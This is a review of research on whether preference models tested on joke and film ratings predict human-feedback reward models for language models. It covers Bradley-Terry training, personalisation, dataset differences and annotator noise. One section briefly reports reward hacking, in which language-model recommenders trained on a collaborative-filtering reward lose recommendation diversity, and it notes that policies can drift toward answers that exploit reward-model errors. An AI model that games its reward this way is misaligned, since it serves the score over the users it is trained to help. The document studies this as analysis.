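# Whether accuracy of preference models trained on joke and movie ratings transfers to learning from human feedback for training language models

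## Rating prediction, reward models and three meanings of transfer

A preference model predicts which of two items a person, or people in general, will prefer. Recommender systems use such models to choose films, songs or products for users. Developers of language models use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that score highly under a preference model fitted to human judgments. Researchers often test new preference models on public collections of ratings, especially Jester (jokes) and MovieLens (films). RLHF instead uses comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether accuracy on joke and film ratings predicts accuracy on these comparisons.

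*Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2000) compared several ways of predicting how visitors to a website would rate jokes. Predictions that used each joke's average rating for everyone were off by an average of 20.3% of the length of the rating scale. The paper's own method, which sorted visitors into groups with similar taste and predicted the group's average, was off by 18.7%. Suppose a laboratory is building a chat assistant with a single reward model, the preference model whose scores serve as the training signal, and its engineers wonder whether to sort their annotators (the people who supply the judgments) into taste groups too. They would have to record who made each judgment and pay each person for more judgments. The joke result supports that expense only if some part of it also holds for judgments of the assistant's answers.

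### Jokes and films as test data

Both collections are rating matrices, with a row per person and a column per item, but Jester's is more than half full and MovieLens 20M's is almost empty. The Jester counts below come from kidzik's *View Jester 1 (public)* (2011), an entry in a machine-learning data repository. The counts for MovieLens 20M, a widely used release of the film ratings, come from GroupLens' *ml 20m README* (2016). The shares and averages are calculated from these counts by division.

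| | Jester | MovieLens 20M |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 jokes | 27,278 films |
| People | 73,421 | 138,493 |
| Ratings | over 4.1 million | 20,000,263 |
| Share of the matrix filled | about 56% | about 0.5% |
| Ratings per person | about 56 | about 144 |
| Scale | −10 to +10, continuous | 0.5 to 5 stars, in half stars |
| Period | April 1999 to May 2003 | January 1995 to March 2015 |

Goldberg and colleagues built Jester as a website. They gathered the first jokes from friends and newsgroups, tried to leave out highly offensive ones, and kept only those that fit on one or two screens. Visitors saw one joke at a time and rated it by clicking on a horizontal bar with about 200 distinct positions. Everyone began with the same ten jokes, and the site then recommended more for them to rate.

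MovieLens is a film recommendation site run by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. Its users mostly choose which films to rate, and the 20M release is a random sample of users with at least 20 ratings. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026), which uses a smaller MovieLens release, adds that the site's interface and earlier recommendations influenced which films people rated. A missing rating in Jester usually means that the visitor left before reaching that joke, but in MovieLens it may mean that the person never wanted to see the film. Missing ratings in MovieLens therefore carry information about taste.

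Neither site asked users to compare two items, so researchers who want comparisons have to derive them from the ratings. The simplest method is to infer that a user who rated one joke +6 and another −2 prefers the first. *PARWiS* (Bhandari, 2026) instead averages each item's ratings over all users and converts the difference between two averages into a probability that one item beats the other. This averaging removes differences in individual taste before the test begins. That suits Bhandari's purpose, which is to find the best of 20 items with few comparisons, but it means the result doesn't show how well individual preferences can be predicted.

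### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard three-step procedure for language models, which starts from a model that can already follow instructions.

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator chooses between two answers. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and advises checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer.

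Engineers then train the reward model. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number for each prompt-answer pair.

The last step is to train the policy, the language model that people will eventually use. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The algorithm tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Without it, training can push the policy towards answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

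Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When an annotator has chosen A, the loss for that comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability:

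loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 0.73 probability that someone prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator does prefer it and 1.31 if they prefer the Zuma answer. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimize the total loss over all comparisons. Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same probability and loss, so comparisons can reveal only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out. Ratings contain more information. A visitor who rates two jokes −8 and −9 has shown a slight preference and a dislike of both, but a comparison would keep only the preference.

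Researchers usually report a preference model's quality as held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training that it predicts correctly. *When Less Is More* (2025) measures this on MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, it randomly splits the comparisons implied by people's ratings into a training set (70%) and a test set (30%), then counts how often the test comparisons favor the film that came out ahead in the training set. It repeats the random split 100 times.

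Goldberg and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, which can change without affecting held-out accuracy. If a method changes its predictions for two jokes from 3 and 1 to 5 and 2, the rating error can change, but the jokes stay in the same order, so held-out accuracy stays the same. The laboratory therefore can't use the improvement from 20.3% to 18.7% to work out how many more comparisons the better method would get right, even on jokes.

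### Pooled and personalised models

The joke averages and the ordinary reward model are both pooled models, which give everyone the same prediction. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, observe that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everybody treats differences in taste as noise around a shared ranking. If 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers and 40% prefer the longer, a pooled model can be right about that pair for at most 60% of them.

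A personalised model makes a prediction that depends on who is judging. Collaborative filtering, the classic way to build one from ratings, assumes that two people who have rated some items alike will rate other items alike. It needs no information about the items themselves, and Goldberg and colleagues used none about the jokes. In their tests, copying the ratings of the single most similar visitor gave an error of 23.8% of the scale, worse than predicting the pooled average, because one person's ratings are erratic. Averaging the ratings of the 80 most similar visitors reduced the error to 18.7%, level with Eigentaste. Uniformly random guesses at uniformly random ratings would give an error of 33%. Most of the improvement over guessing came from knowing which jokes people in general find funny, and personalisation reduced the error by only about another third of a point on a 20-point scale.

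A later form of collaborative filtering describes each person as a mixture of a few basic tastes. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models. Suppose the tastes are for brevity and detail, and a short answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, while a long answer scores the reverse. Someone with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on detail gives the short answer 1.6 and the long one 0.4, and by the Bradley-Terry formula prefers the short one with probability 0.77. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the probability falls to 0.31. In practice, the fitting procedure finds both the tastes and the weights from the comparisons, without anyone naming the tastes in advance. For a new user it estimates only the weights, which takes few judgments. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses much the same construction and estimates each new user's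 weights with ordinary logistic regression.

Bose and colleagues explain that this idea is harder to apply to a language model than to a catalogue because there are far more possible items. Jester has 100 columns, each with some 41,000 ratings. In RLHF, an item is a prompt together with an answer, and the number of possible items is the size of the model's vocabulary (32,000 to 128,000 word pieces) raised to the power of the text's length, which is too many to give each its own column. *LoRe* replaces the columns with a function that reads the text and computes its scores on the basic tastes, so its accuracy depends on how well that function handles new text. A joke recommender does not have this problem. *CoPL* (2025) reports another obstacle for versions of collaborative filtering that work on a graph of people and items. Many of them assume that a link between a person and an item means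 the person likes it, but a comparison of two answers shows only that one is better than the other.

Personalised models also need several judgments from each person. Aiyer and Shao cite the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. The data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, compared with 56 ratings per person in Jester and 144 in MovieLens.

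### Three meanings of transfer

The laboratory's question of whether the joke result "transfers" can mean three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Predictor transfer means that a model fitted to ratings also predicts people's judgments of answers, with little or no refitting. The idea hardly applies to Eigentaste, because a table of 100 jokes has no entry for an answer about South African politics, but it does apply to a model that takes text as input. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) predicted Jester ratings by passing each joke through a pretrained language model, and one could feed an answer to the same predictor. There is little reason to expect a good result, because what makes a joke funny has little to do with what makes an answer correct.

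Method transfer means the method that performs best on ratings also performs best on comparisons of answers, after researchers refit every method to the new data. Researchers who test a new method on Jester or MovieLens and recommend it for RLHF usually need this kind of transfer, because they propose reusing the method, not the model trained on ratings. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) illustrates why going from ratings to RLHF seems natural. It describes both settings in the same terms: each user has a fixed set of comparisons, and each comparison has a context, which may be a prompt in RLHF or a user profile in a recommender system. This shared description guarantees that the same algorithm will run on both kinds of data, but not that it will outperform the same competing methods on both.

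Bhandari's results show that one algorithm's advantage over another can shrink even between jokes and films. With a limit of 40 comparisons among 20 items, the PARWiS algorithm found the best joke in 14 of 30 runs, while Double Thompson Sampling, an established algorithm, found it in 5. On MovieLens, PARWiS found the best film in 5 runs and Double Thompson Sampling in 4. A variant of PARWiS that had tied for first place on jokes found the best film in only 3. Differences that small could be due to chance. Bhandari attributes the poor results on films to the top two films being nearly indistinguishable, which is a property of the 20 films selected and not of the algorithms.

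Policy transfer means that higher accuracy on ratings leads to a better language model after training. This is what developers care about, and it requires more than method transfer. A reward model may predict held-out comparisons more accurately and still guide training less well, because training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which may be unlike any that annotators compared.

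*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) documents such a failure in language models that recommend items from a catalogue and receive a collaborative-filtering model's scores as their reward. The collaborative-filtering model gave different people different recommendations when it ranked the catalogue directly. The language model trained on its scores could end up recommending fewer different items across all users, even when its accuracy hardly changed. The paper concludes that the personalised ranking ability "does not automatically carry over" to the language model. Both models dealt with the same catalogue, so a change of subject matter cannot explain the loss, but a laboratory that moves from jokes to answers would face that change as well.

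### Papers that come near the question

Gowaikar and colleagues come closest to stating the problem. With RLHF in mind, they wanted to measure whether preference models serve some people worse than others, which required knowing who had made each judgment. Several prominent datasets, including Helpful and Harmless, WebGPT and Safe RLHF, do not record this, so they used Jester and ratings of street scenes in Montreal, and called for the release of feedback data that identify the annotator. They do not test whether their findings hold for judgments of language-model answers. Their selection also makes the Jester data less typical, because they kept only visitors who had rated all 100 jokes and from these chose the 1,000 whose tastes differed most. More suitable data have since become available, and Bose and colleagues credit newer datasets with making work on personalised language models possible.

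One experiment in *FedRLHF* (2024) uses MovieLens data from ten randomly chosen users. A simulator looks up a user's actual ratings of two films and reports which is higher. The paper acknowledges that real human feedback is "often sparse, noisy, and heterogeneous".

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) is one of the few papers to test the same method on both film preferences and language model training. The method is meant to give each group of people influence over the policy in proportion to the group's size. A single setting trades that proportionality against the win rate, the chance that the policy's choice beats a baseline choice. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, raising the setting increased the win rate from 0.60 to 0.78 and cut the measure of proportionality from 0.49 to zero. The language model test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, trained on comparisons of answers that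 GPT-4.1 had judged in place of people. For groups that differed in expertise, the win rate stayed at 0.76 and proportionality fell only from 0.14 to 0.13, though the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the film test raised the setting further. The paper attributes the weaker pattern mainly to noise, since GPT-4.1 also had to estimate which group each answer suited, and calls the findings "initial evidence of scalability". Because the experiment included no human judgments of answers, it cannot show whether noise hid the pattern seen on films or the pattern was weaker to begin with.

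## Tests of preference models on joke and movie ratings

Gowaikar and colleagues used Jester to measure how unevenly a preference model's errors are distributed across people. They chose it because it records who gave each rating.

### Unequal errors on jokes

Gowaikar and colleagues selected their 1,000 visitors to have widely differing tastes. They used principal component analysis, which reduces long lists of numbers to the few dimensions along which the lists vary most, and picked visitors who were far apart on those dimensions. They also rescaled each person's ratings to lie between −1 and 1, because some people use only part of the rating scale. Their model, built on the pretrained language model BART, took a joke as input and returned one score. It was a pooled model because it had no information about who was judging.

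Each visitor's mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, averaged about 0.26 across all visitors. The fifth of visitors with the largest errors had 4.8 times the total error of the fifth with the smallest. As training went on, the average error fell but the inequality between visitors grew, so a developer who watched only the average would have seen steady improvement. A more elaborate rescaling method, which adjusts each person's scores based on everyone else's, cut the ratio to 2.8 but raised the average error to 0.89. Some of that rise may come from the rescaling itself, since it changes the units of the error.

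Every visitor had rated every joke, so the inequality can't come from having more data on some people than on others. Gowaikar and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences in how people rate. Squared error tends to be higher for people who use the ends of the scale. Suppose the model predicts ratings of 0.2 and 0.1 for two jokes, which one visitor rates 0.3 and 0 and another rates 0.9 and −0.9. The mean squared error is 0.01 for the first visitor and about 0.75 for the second, yet the model ranks the jokes correctly for both. The ratio of 4.8 is therefore a poor guide to how unequal held-out accuracy on comparisons would be.

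The same paper's street-scene data are closer to RLHF data because people actually compared items. Twenty-two people made 19,990 comparisons of places in Montreal, and the model was about 1.4 times as accurate for the fifth of people it predicted best as for the fifth it predicted worst. Its overall accuracy was only about 51%, and personalising the model by adding an input that identified the judge did not raise it.

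### Turning ratings into comparisons

Most tests on Jester and MovieLens have to manufacture comparisons, and the recipe affects the result. Bhandari follows Sheth and Rajkumar, who devised the PARWiS algorithm, and applies the logistic function to the difference between two average ratings. If joke A averages 1.2 and joke B averages 0.7, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.2 − 0.7))) = 0.62

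and a simulated judge picks A in 62% of comparisons.

This probability depends on the units of the scale. If Jester's scale ran from −1 to 1 instead of −10 to 10, the same two jokes would average 0.12 and 0.07, and the judge would pick A only 51% of the time. The units also affect Bhandari's contrast between jokes and films. The reported separation between the top two items implies that the best joke led the second by 1.4 points and beat it 81% of the time, while the best film led by 0.11 stars and won 53% of the time. If the 4.5-star film scale were stretched to the length of the joke scale, the best film would lead by half a point and win 62% of the time. Finding the best film was harder partly because a star is a bigger unit than a Jester point. The choice of items also matters. In Sheth and Rajkumar's selection of jokes, the top two were so close that the better one would win only 57%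 of the time.

Averaging also erases disagreement. Suppose three visitors rate three jokes:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor 1 | 8 | 2 | −3 |
| Visitor 2 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Visitor 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The averages put A first and C last, and the formula has A beating C 84% of the time. Yet visitors 2 and 3 both prefer C to A. If each visitor votes according to their own ratings, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Comparisons simulated from averages contain cycles only by chance, because averages can always be ranked. These comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model by construction, so they can't show how well a method works when real judgments don't fit it.

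Converting each person's ratings into comparisons separately preserves disagreement between people, which any test of a personalised model needs. But one person's ratings always imply a consistent order, so the comparisons lack the contradictions that can arise when people compare items directly. MovieLens ratings also take only ten values, so many pairs of films tie. A visitor who rated 56 jokes yields up to 1,540 comparisons, all derived from the same 56 ratings. If "A over B" and "B over C" are in the training data, they already imply "A over C" in the test data. A personalised model can then score well on the test without learning anything about the person's taste in new jokes. Holding out ratings instead of comparisons avoids this problem.

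### How much personalisation helps with jokes

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) held out ratings in this way. It reanalyses ten public datasets of judgments about faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. Its joke ratings come from a later Jester release with 150 jokes, and cover the 11,067 people who rated at least 50 of them. Differences between the jokes' average ratings accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings. By subtraction, about 32% came from some people giving higher ratings overall. The remaining 60% was individual reaction to particular jokes, mixed with noise.

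Higashi's model describes each joke by eight numbers and each person by four, and it infers a person's four numbers from some of their ratings. Higashi trained it on 90% of the people. For each person in the remaining 10%, the model received 20 or 50 ratings and predicted the others. Higashi measured accuracy by the correlation between a person's predicted and actual ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

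The average rating of each joke had a correlation of 0.34. Higashi found weaker shared preferences for jokes than for anything else in the study. The average had a correlation of 0.59 for the attractiveness of faces. Personalisation added 0.039 with 20 ratings per person and 0.056 with 50. These gains are small but certain because the sample is large.

A plain collaborative filter did better than Higashi's model. It predicts a new person's ratings by regression from the ratings of thousands of earlier people, without summarising anyone's taste in a few numbers. Its gain was about 0.06 with 20 ratings, 0.10 with 50 and 0.13 with 100. Doubling the size of Higashi's model raised its gain with 50 ratings to 0.070, and enlarging it again added almost nothing. Apparently, a few dimensions aren't enough to describe taste in jokes. The Jester results therefore give little support to the method that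 Bose and colleagues brought to language models, which assumes that a few dimensions can describe taste in answers.

Correlations can be roughly converted to held-out accuracy. If predicted and actual ratings are jointly normal, a model with correlation r orders a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. On that assumption, the average rating orders about 61% of joke pairs correctly, Higashi's model 63% with 50 ratings, and the collaborative filter 66% with 100. If ratings of language model answers followed the same pattern, a laboratory would have to collect dozens of judgments from every annotator to gain two to five percentage points from personalising its reward model.

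Higashi also reports accuracy on pairs. When two jokes had the same average rating, the personalised model correctly predicted which one a person ranked higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For artworks, the figure was 62%.

The study also tests whether some people's tastes run opposite to the majority's. In the main art dataset, 28% of people had the opposite preference to the population on the main dimension of taste, which runs from abstract to figurative. A pooled model would steer those people towards works they like less. For jokes, allowing for such reversals raised the correlation by only 0.004 to 0.007. Higashi cautions that most people had rated too few jokes to establish how common reversals are.

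### The same people judging different things

Jester and MovieLens have different users, so they can't show whether someone whose taste in jokes is easy to predict also has predictable taste in films. Higashi had data that allow this kind of comparison for artworks, fashion images and landscapes, because the same 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, had rated all three. The artworks came from the main art dataset, so two groups had rated the same pictures.

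| Items | People | Correlation using the average rating | Gain from personalisation | Ratings used per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 11,067 | 0.34 | 0.039 | 20 |
| Faces | 2,501 | 0.59 | 0.033 | 20 |
| Artworks, main group | 551 | 0.44 | 0.123 | 100 |
| Artworks, students | 129 | 0.48 | 0.028 | 100 |
| Landscapes, students | 129 | 0.48 | 0.009 | 100 |
| Fashion, students | 129 | 0.43 | 0.002 | 100 |

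The gain in prediction accuracy from personalisation for a given student in one subject was unrelated to that student's gain in another. For example, students with unusual taste in paintings that the model could learn did not tend to have learnable taste in landscapes. This result is weaker than it sounds because the gains in fashion and landscapes were close to zero, and in both subjects the personalised model did worse than using each image's average rating. Differences between students in such small gains may be mostly noise, which would not correlate across subjects even if the students' true gains did.

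The accuracy of the model's predictions for a student did carry over between subjects, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.40. How closely the student followed the majority also carried over. Students who agreed with each other about art tended to agree about fashion and landscapes too, which is encouraging for collaborative filtering because it works by finding people who agree. However, all three subjects are visual and all the judgments are aesthetic, so the results are much weaker evidence that two people who agree about landscapes would also agree about explanations of a tax form.

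The gain from personalisation also depends on who is judging. Among art raters doing the same kind of task, it was more than four times as large in the main group as among the students. Sample size does not explain the difference, because the gain stayed at 0.093 or more when Higashi cut the main group down to 129 people with a similar number of ratings each. So a good result from one website's visitors may not hold for another group judging the same items.

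### Predicting jokes nobody has rated

In all the joke results above, the model predicted ratings of jokes that other people had already rated, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. Higashi tried the equivalent for jokes by replacing the learned description of each joke with a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. This failed because the embeddings predicted even a joke's average rating with a correlation of only 0.21, so they gave the personalised part of the model no useful information. The same approach succeeded for unseen faces and artworks, where image embeddings carried more of the relevant information. The small number of jokes may also have contributed, since 150 is very few for learning what makes a text funny.

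*Jokes Aside* (De Ponte, 2026) supports the view that embeddings capture little of what makes a joke funny. De Ponte used embeddings to calculate how well each of a pun's two meanings fits and how far apart the meanings are. On 521 short jokes, the best model using these measures predicted the rating class with 57.1% accuracy, below the 61.5% of an older method based on word counts. On a larger set of puns, the best result was 51.1%. But De Ponte reduced each embedding to four hand-designed measures, and a model that used the full embedding might do better.

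Using a language model to compare jokes, instead of relying on embeddings, gives better results. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, had language models compare two jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour. They then fitted a regression that predicts from these features which joke people prefer. They trained one version on each of three datasets: Reddit jokes with preferences inferred from votes, jokes judged by assessors recruited through the company Scale AI, and machine-written one-liners compared by visitors to a website called Humor Arena. Then they tested each version on all three:

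| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

In this test of transfer, a predictor's accuracy on its own dataset was a poor guide to its accuracy on the others. The Reddit version had the highest score on its own dataset but was close to guessing on the other two, while the Scale AI version had the lowest score on its own dataset and transferred best. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and Reddit votes also reflect how many people saw a joke. A model can reach 83% accuracy by learning patterns specific to one forum. Still, if predictions of what is funny transfer this unevenly between sets of jokes, there is little reason to trust them on answers that aren't meant to be funny.

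Tikhonov and Ivanov also tried scoring each joke separately and comparing the scores. Accuracy within each dataset fell to 63% on Reddit, 58% on Scale AI and 45% on Humor Arena. An ordinary reward model also scores each answer separately, so this less accurate version is closer to what RLHF uses. The full system, which generated many jokes and used the preference model to choose among them, came first in the English and Chinese parts of a joke-writing competition judged by people. The competition did not measure the preference model's contribution separately from that of the language models that wrote the jokes.

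In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) gave language models jokes from Jester and, without training them on ratings, asked them to estimate what share of people would give each rating. On the benchmark's scale, 100 means a perfect prediction and 0 means one no better than assuming that every rating is equally common. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across 20 datasets of human responses. On Jester, even the best models did extremely poorly, often scoring below 0.

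Hu and colleagues group Jester with questionnaires on manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, and suggest that alignment training keeps models from imitating such responses. The scoring method, which divides a model's error by the distance between people's answers and a uniform spread, may also partly explain the low score. An error of 0.15 gives a score of 63 when that distance is 0.40, but −50 when it is 0.10. People disagree widely about jokes, which can bring their answers closer to uniform and make a low score more likely. The models also date from early 2025, several generations ago. The test measures how well a model predicts the spread of ratings in a whole population. A model could get that spread wrong and still correctly predict which of two jokes most people, or a particular person, would prefer.

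### Whether the best method stays the best

Method transfer requires methods to keep their ranking when the data changes. This can be tested between recommendation datasets before it is tested between ratings and RLHF. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets, including one version of Jester and three of MovieLens. It treats each dataset as a round of matches between algorithms and uses the Bradley-Terry model to combine the results into one overall ranking.

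The usefulness of such a ranking for new data was tested by building it from 79 datasets and checking it on the other ten, five times. The top-ranked algorithm was the best on 24% of the new datasets and among the best three on 78%. Picking one of the 14 algorithms at random would find the best 7% of the time.

Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.489 between the overall ranking and the rankings on new datasets. That means about 74% of pairs of algorithms kept their order. But two of the 14 algorithms recommend items at random, and they came last in every group of datasets in the paper. If they also came last on every individual dataset, only about 65% of pairs among the other 12 algorithms kept their order, compared with 50% by chance.

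Some of the changes in rank are large and have a clear cause. SASRec, a neural network that learns from the order in which someone chose items, ranked first on the datasets where order matters most and tenth on those where it matters least. ALS, an older method that ignores order, rose from eleventh to second. When the researchers shuffled the order of events in the first group of datasets and retrained all the algorithms, those that rely on order lost their lead. A method's rank therefore depends on whether the data contain the kind of information it uses, and a developer can check for that information before adopting the method.

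These tests measure whether an item the person later used appears high in an algorithm's list of ten recommendations, whether or not the person liked it, so they don't directly measure preference prediction. The algorithms' rankings might be more stable if the task were to predict which of two items someone prefers, but they might be less stable with prompts and answers instead of catalogues of items.

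The number of comparisons can matter as much as the dataset. When Bhandari allowed 40 comparisons on jokes, PARWiS clearly outperformed Double Thompson Sampling. With 80, each found the best joke in 14 of 30 runs, and PARWiS had not improved. A laboratory with thousands of comparisons would learn little from the result at 40.

### Memorised ratings

Scores on MovieLens can also be too high because a language model may recall test ratings instead of predicting them, if its training text included the files. The ratings have been free to download for years, and the 20M release ends in 2015, long before any current language model was trained. Hu and colleagues call this kind of contamination an inherent risk of their benchmark. They argue that it matters less when a model has to predict how a whole group responds, because the group's response does not appear directly in the files. Individual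 users' ratings of films do appear there, so this argument does not apply to predicting them.

Using general knowledge about films to predict ratings is fair, unlike recalling memorised ratings. A language model trained on thousands of reviews can predict high ratings for *The Godfather* because the reviews show that it is widely admired. Such knowledge would still be of little help in comparing two new answers to a new prompt, which have no reputation. Researchers can separate the effects of memorisation and general knowledge by hiding the titles, or by testing on ratings collected after the model's training ended. Without such checks, a comparison on MovieLens favours methods built on language models over collaborative filters, which use only ID numbers for users and films, and memorisation could determine which method ranks first.

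## How human feedback data differ from ratings

SASRec fell in Grishina and colleagues' rankings, which is a reason to check what human feedback data contain before expecting the best method on other data to also be the best on them.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents PRISM, in which 1,500 people talked to language models and scored the models' answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, in which annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four answers. The table compares both with the rating collections and with Helpful and Harmless (HH), an older set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The feedback counts come from Zhang and colleagues, and each average is one count divided by another.

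| | Jester | MovieLens 20M | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73,421 | 138,493 | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judgments | over 4.1 million | 20,000,263 | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Judgments per person | about 56 | about 144 | about 1,470 | about 18 | about 65 |
| Judges per joke, film or prompt | about 41,000 | about 730 | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
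| Data show who judged | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback datasets can have as many judgments per person as ratings datasets. Community Alignment's annotators made slightly more judgments each than Jester's users. HH's annotators each made about ten times as many as MovieLens users, but the released data don't show which annotator made each judgment, so nobody can fit a personalised model to them.

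The datasets differ far more in how much overlap there is between the items people judged. Every Jester visitor rated the same first ten jokes, so any two visitors can be compared directly. In PRISM, no two people judged answers to the same prompt, so a collaborative filter that identifies items only by number would have no basis for matching people with similar tastes. It would need to use the text, for example to relate one person's question about abortion to another's about euthanasia. Community Alignment has some overlap because it includes shared prompts, which makes it the closest of the three feedback collections to a rating matrix.

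The range of prompts also affects how much people disagree. PRISM deliberately targeted controversial and value-laden topics. Its annotators probably disagree more than people who compare two answers about a spreadsheet formula. A large benefit from personalisation on PRISM might therefore not appear in everyday use.

### Which answers people get to compare

The jokes in Jester and the films in MovieLens existed before anyone rated them. In RLHF, language models usually write the answers that people compare, and these comparisons can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in what the preference is about.

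Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all, and showed each person 20 everyday prompts with four answers each. They had curated three of the answers to express different values, such as religious or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model asked four times gave no answer that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first.

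A grieving person who would prefer an answer that mentions their faith can't express that preference if all four answers on offer are secular. Feedback data may therefore contain less disagreement than exists among the people who supplied them. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Language models trained on such sets, with GPT-4o choosing the answers that fit a given value, expressed that value better than the original models about 70% to 90% of the time. For models trained on ordinary sets, the figure was close to 50%. If a personalised method improves results on joke ratings but not on feedback data, the only reason may be that the answers were too alike.

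### What annotators are asked to judge

Jester users rated jokes by their own taste, so there were no wrong answers, whereas RLHF annotators often apply someone else's standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and selected annotators partly because their rankings agreed with the researchers'. This procedure removes differences in taste before training begins, which also removes most of what a personalised model could learn. PRISM is closer to Jester in this respect because it gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

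Instructions can also change the rule people use to choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a simple driving game. Participants learned how many points each move, coin and goal was worth, then compared two short stretches of driving. Under one preference model, people favour the stretch that earns more points, while under another they favour the stretch with better decisions, such as heading for a valuable goal instead of collecting a nearby coin.

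Showing participants the points for each stretch made their choices fit the points model significantly better than a control group's choices did, and showing them a measure of decision quality did the same for the decisions model. Training people to apply either model also made their choices fit that model better, with ten people per group. In a new game, training still shifted choices towards the points model but not towards the decisions model. The researchers attributed the missing shift to fatigue. Asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path they preferred, moved their choices slightly but significantly towards the points model. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant change.

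Most RLHF for language models uses comparisons of single answers, where the two models are largely equivalent, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to chat assistants. But the experiment shows that the same people, with the same knowledge of what is valuable, can produce data that fit different preference models. How well a method ranks on feedback data may therefore depend on the labelling instructions as well as the annotators.

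### Whether feedback is noisier than ratings

Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as inherently noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. The simplest test of noise is to ask the same person the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with pairs of answers to participants' own questions, in which one answer was written with access to facts about the participant and the other without. Three days after the first session, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

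They preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is so small that even if all 75 judgments were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 77%. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so outright reversals may have been rarer than 32%.

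Ratings are noisy too, but Jester and MovieLens have only one rating for each person and item, so neither shows how often people would change their minds. Suppose people rated two jokes twice. For the same joke to come out ahead both times in 68% of cases, matching the judgments of answers, the first and second ratings of a joke would need a correlation of 0.54, by the same formula that converts Higashi's correlations into held-out accuracy. The judgments of answers are noisier than joke ratings only if repeat ratings of jokes correlate more strongly than that. Higashi's results don't settle whether they do. The best predictions of joke ratings had a correlation of about 0.47 with the actual ratings, which requires a repeat correlation of at least 0.47², or 0.22.

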